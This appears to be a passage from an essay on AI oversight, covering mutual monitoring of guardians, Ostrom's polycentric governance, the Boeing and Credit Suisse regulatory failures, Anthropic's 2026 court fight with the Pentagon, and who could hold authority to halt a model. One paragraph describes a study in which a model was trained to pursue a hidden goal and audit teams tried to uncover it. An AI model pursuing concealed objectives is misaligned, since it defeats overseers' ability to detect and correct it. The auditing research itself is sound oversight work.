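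The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the regress in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He treated enforcers as people with their own interests who might take a bribe, whereas economists who design rules often assume honest enforcement. One way out is for a limited number of guardians to watch each other. If A watches B, B watches C and C watches A, everyone is watched without an endless chain of guardians.

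Mutual monitoring fails when the guardians are better off staying silent than reporting each other. Suppose A would earn a 1-point bonus for exposing B's mistake, but B's friend C would then expose one of A's mistakes, and A would lose 3 points. A will keep quiet, and so will the others if they reason the same way.

Monitoring also fails if nobody can tell whether the monitor is looking. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), David Rahman suggests occasionally having someone break the rules on purpose and rewarding the monitor for noticing. In tests of this kind reported in 2015, undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

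AI evaluators can take a similar test. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, failed. A regulator could plant flaws like this one to check whether embedded evaluators are competent and whether a company gives them enough access.

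Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found that many communities managed fisheries, forests and irrigation well without a single authority in charge. She called a system polycentric if it had several partly independent centres of decision-making that took account of each other. In the long-lasting arrangements she described in *Governing the Commons* (1990), the monitors were usually users of the resource or answered to them, and penalties started small.

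Rosenbacke and colleagues want to apply this idea to AI, with companies, investors and governments each using whatever power they already have. A legislature that funds a military AI programme, for example, could withhold the money until the military names the person who can stop each system. The military would have to disclose that a record of each decision exists, but could keep the details classified.

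Several overseers are much less useful if they share a weakness. Suppose each of three overseers would miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If they work independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they all rely on the same test report from the developer, all three could miss it as much as 30% of the time. Having several overseers who can each stop a model also means that more harmless models are stopped. If each of the three independently stops 5% of harmless models by mistake, together they will stop about 14%.

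Ostrom's communities also had clear boundaries. A village can exclude a fisherman who takes too many fish, but a country can't easily exclude an AI agent that runs on servers abroad. And each centre may leave an expensive problem for the others to solve. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that nobody can finally settle who guards the guardians. Still, all three answers make it harder for one person's failure to harm everyone.

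### Boeing and Credit Suisse

The Boeing employees who helped certify the 737 MAX for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still worked under Boeing managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did such work for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing had added software to the aircraft that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not know.

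The first crash, in October 2018, gave the FAA a second chance. It estimated that without a fix the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second plane crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe followed a day later, and the FAA did so on 13 March. Having several regulators helped, as Ostrom might have expected, but only after the second crash.

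An AI regulator that leaves some testing to the developer needs enough experts of its own to recognise unreliable results. The company's testers also need protection from managers who want favourable results.

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, knew a great deal about Credit Suisse's problems before the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. It carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022, recorded 382 points that needed action, and rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA used many of its powers but never the strongest.

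FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had an understandable reason to hesitate. Withdrawing a global bank's licence could have caused the panic it wanted to prevent, and it had no power to impose fines, a milder form of pressure. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if its only serious power were to shut down a model that hospitals and banks used every day. It would be more likely to act if it could also stop a single test or delay the next release.

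FINMA did have an overseer. In December 2024, 21 months after Credit Suisse collapsed, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised the regulator for a 2017 concession that let the bank appear better capitalised than it was.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to punish Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

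Dario Amodei explained the two limits in emails that appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He did not think Claude was reliable enough to fight without human control, and he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

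On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, which would mean treating the same company as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

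Hegseth had relied on two laws that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One went to Judge Rita Lin's district court in California and the other to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 report on foreign threats | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
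| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. He warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the company has no access to models already running on military systems. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Lin concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

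The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave more weight to what Anthropic could build into later versions of Claude. It reasoned that the company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that those refusals had already stopped government users more than once. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Lin had noted, about the same operation, that Amodei told the department he had no objection.

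Anthropic's good intentions did not help it under the 2018 law. The majority wrote that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading an official could treat almost any developer as a supply chain risk, even for a rule against helping with a coup.

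Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She concluded from "sabotage" and the law's other verbs that "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion.

A federal court ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But Lin also ruled against Hegseth's much wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic, and neither ruling cancels the other.

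On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

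### Who should set the limits on military use

Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer argues that a supplier is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't make plans that depend on a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

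As an example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for the company to answer.

The next company to refuse might also have worse reasons than Anthropic's. Rightly or wrongly, one businessman, Elon Musk, affected the course of the war in Ukraine in 2022 when he refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships.

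Anthropic's supporters can reply that a promise to act lawfully offers little protection when the executive interprets the law in secret. A secret court approved the programme Wyden asked about, and the agency used it to collect Americans' phone records for years before a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it.

A supplier that refuses a government's demands can also partly replace the soldiers and officials who might once have refused. That check disappears if the government can ruin any company that refuses. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

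Both sides can be right, because choosing a supplier is different from punishing one. Lin accepted that the department may buy its AI from anyone it likes. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, wrote, "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." The department could have let the contract end, but it went too far when it tried to stop other companies from doing non-defence business with Anthropic.

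A supplier's right to withdraw protects the public only weakly, because another company will often take the work, as happened after Google left Project Maven. Congress could protect the public better by passing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and a company that objected to a lawful use would be disagreeing with an elected legislature rather than making up for a missing law.

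### Four possible holders of the authority to halt

The Anthropic dispute was about using a model. Someone must also decide when to halt one, and the table compares four candidates.

| | Capture | Expertise | Secrecy | Speed | Democratic standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | High risk, because it also uses the models | Good, especially in intelligence agencies | Can see classified work but can also hide its own mistakes | Hours | Voters choose its leader |
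| Independent agency | Moderate risk, since staff may want jobs in the industry | Good if it can afford specialists | Can protect trade secrets and report to legislators | Days or weeks | Indirect, through the legislature that creates it |
| Court | Low risk | Limited; relies on witnesses | Mostly public, but often defers to officials on security | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final one | Unelected, but applies laws that legislators passed |
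| International body | High risk from powerful member states | Good if states lend experts | States hold back military secrets | Months or years | Can represent every country at risk, but no voter elects it |

The executive can act fastest. Hegseth banned Anthropic about an hour after Trump's post, without first giving the company a chance to respond. Speed is most useful when officials know what they are stopping, and the White House accord does little to inform them because no public authority receives the companies' audit reports (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*).

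Courts are more independent, but they can act only after somebody sues. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even on an accelerated schedule. In April it refused to suspend the supply-risk designation while the case was pending. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during an active conflict.

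Judges do not always believe officials. Just Security notes that the Supreme Court rejected a new census question in 2019 because the government's reason for it seemed "contrived". A year earlier, the court had upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, largely because it deferred to the government on national security. An official who wants to avoid close questioning therefore has a reason to describe a decision about AI as a security matter.

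An international body could bind rival countries, but only if they cooperate. The International Atomic Energy Agency found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its nuclear safeguards agreement, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. Powerful members can also remove an inconvenient inspector. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. An international body would still answer Görgen's complaint that most of the world is excluded from the meetings where AI companies and the US government make these decisions.

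An independent agency is the best choice to order a first, short halt of a commercial model. A court could then hear an appeal within days, and the agency would have to persuade the court before extending the halt. The agency should have no power to direct the models it stops or to use them for other purposes. It should also apply published rules to every developer, so that an official can't use a safety halt to punish a critic.

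The agency's independence would need defending. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law gave them fixed terms and allowed a president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. An agency whose leaders fear dismissal is unlikely to stop a military programme that the president wants. Legislators would have to oversee those programmes themselves. They would need expert staff with security clearance, a legal way to disclose serious abuses, and a willingness to cut off funding.

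### Restraint and authoritarian rivals

Many people who accept that AI needs checks worry that if democracies restrain their companies and armies while China does not, the most powerful AI could end up with a government that no court or free press can restrain. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely.

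The objection is much stronger against some restraints than others. Banning mass surveillance of Americans or requiring the government to name the official responsible for each military system would barely affect the country's ability to deter China. A ban on autonomous weapons might weaken deterrence more if a rival's drones could react faster than any human operator, although drones that attack the wrong targets would give the rival little advantage. A long halt to training would give a rival the most time to catch up.

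Elections do not seem to have made democracies weak in war. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won more than three-quarters of the wars they fought since 1815. They argued that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters punish defeat. Michael Desch replied in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that other advantages, such as wealth and strong allies, explain much of this record. Even if he is right, the record gives little reason to think that a country must free its leaders from checks to win.

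Rivals can sometimes restrain each other too. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Inspectors could check limits on AI training in a similar way, because the largest training runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Checking how an army used a model would be much harder, because the army could copy the model onto a computer inspectors don't know about.

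The officials and companies that want fewer checks often supply the estimates of how far ahead a rival is. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead, and satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to launch. Before legislators give up a check on AI because of China, they should have someone outside the AI programme estimate how many months of delay the check would cause and how large the American lead is.
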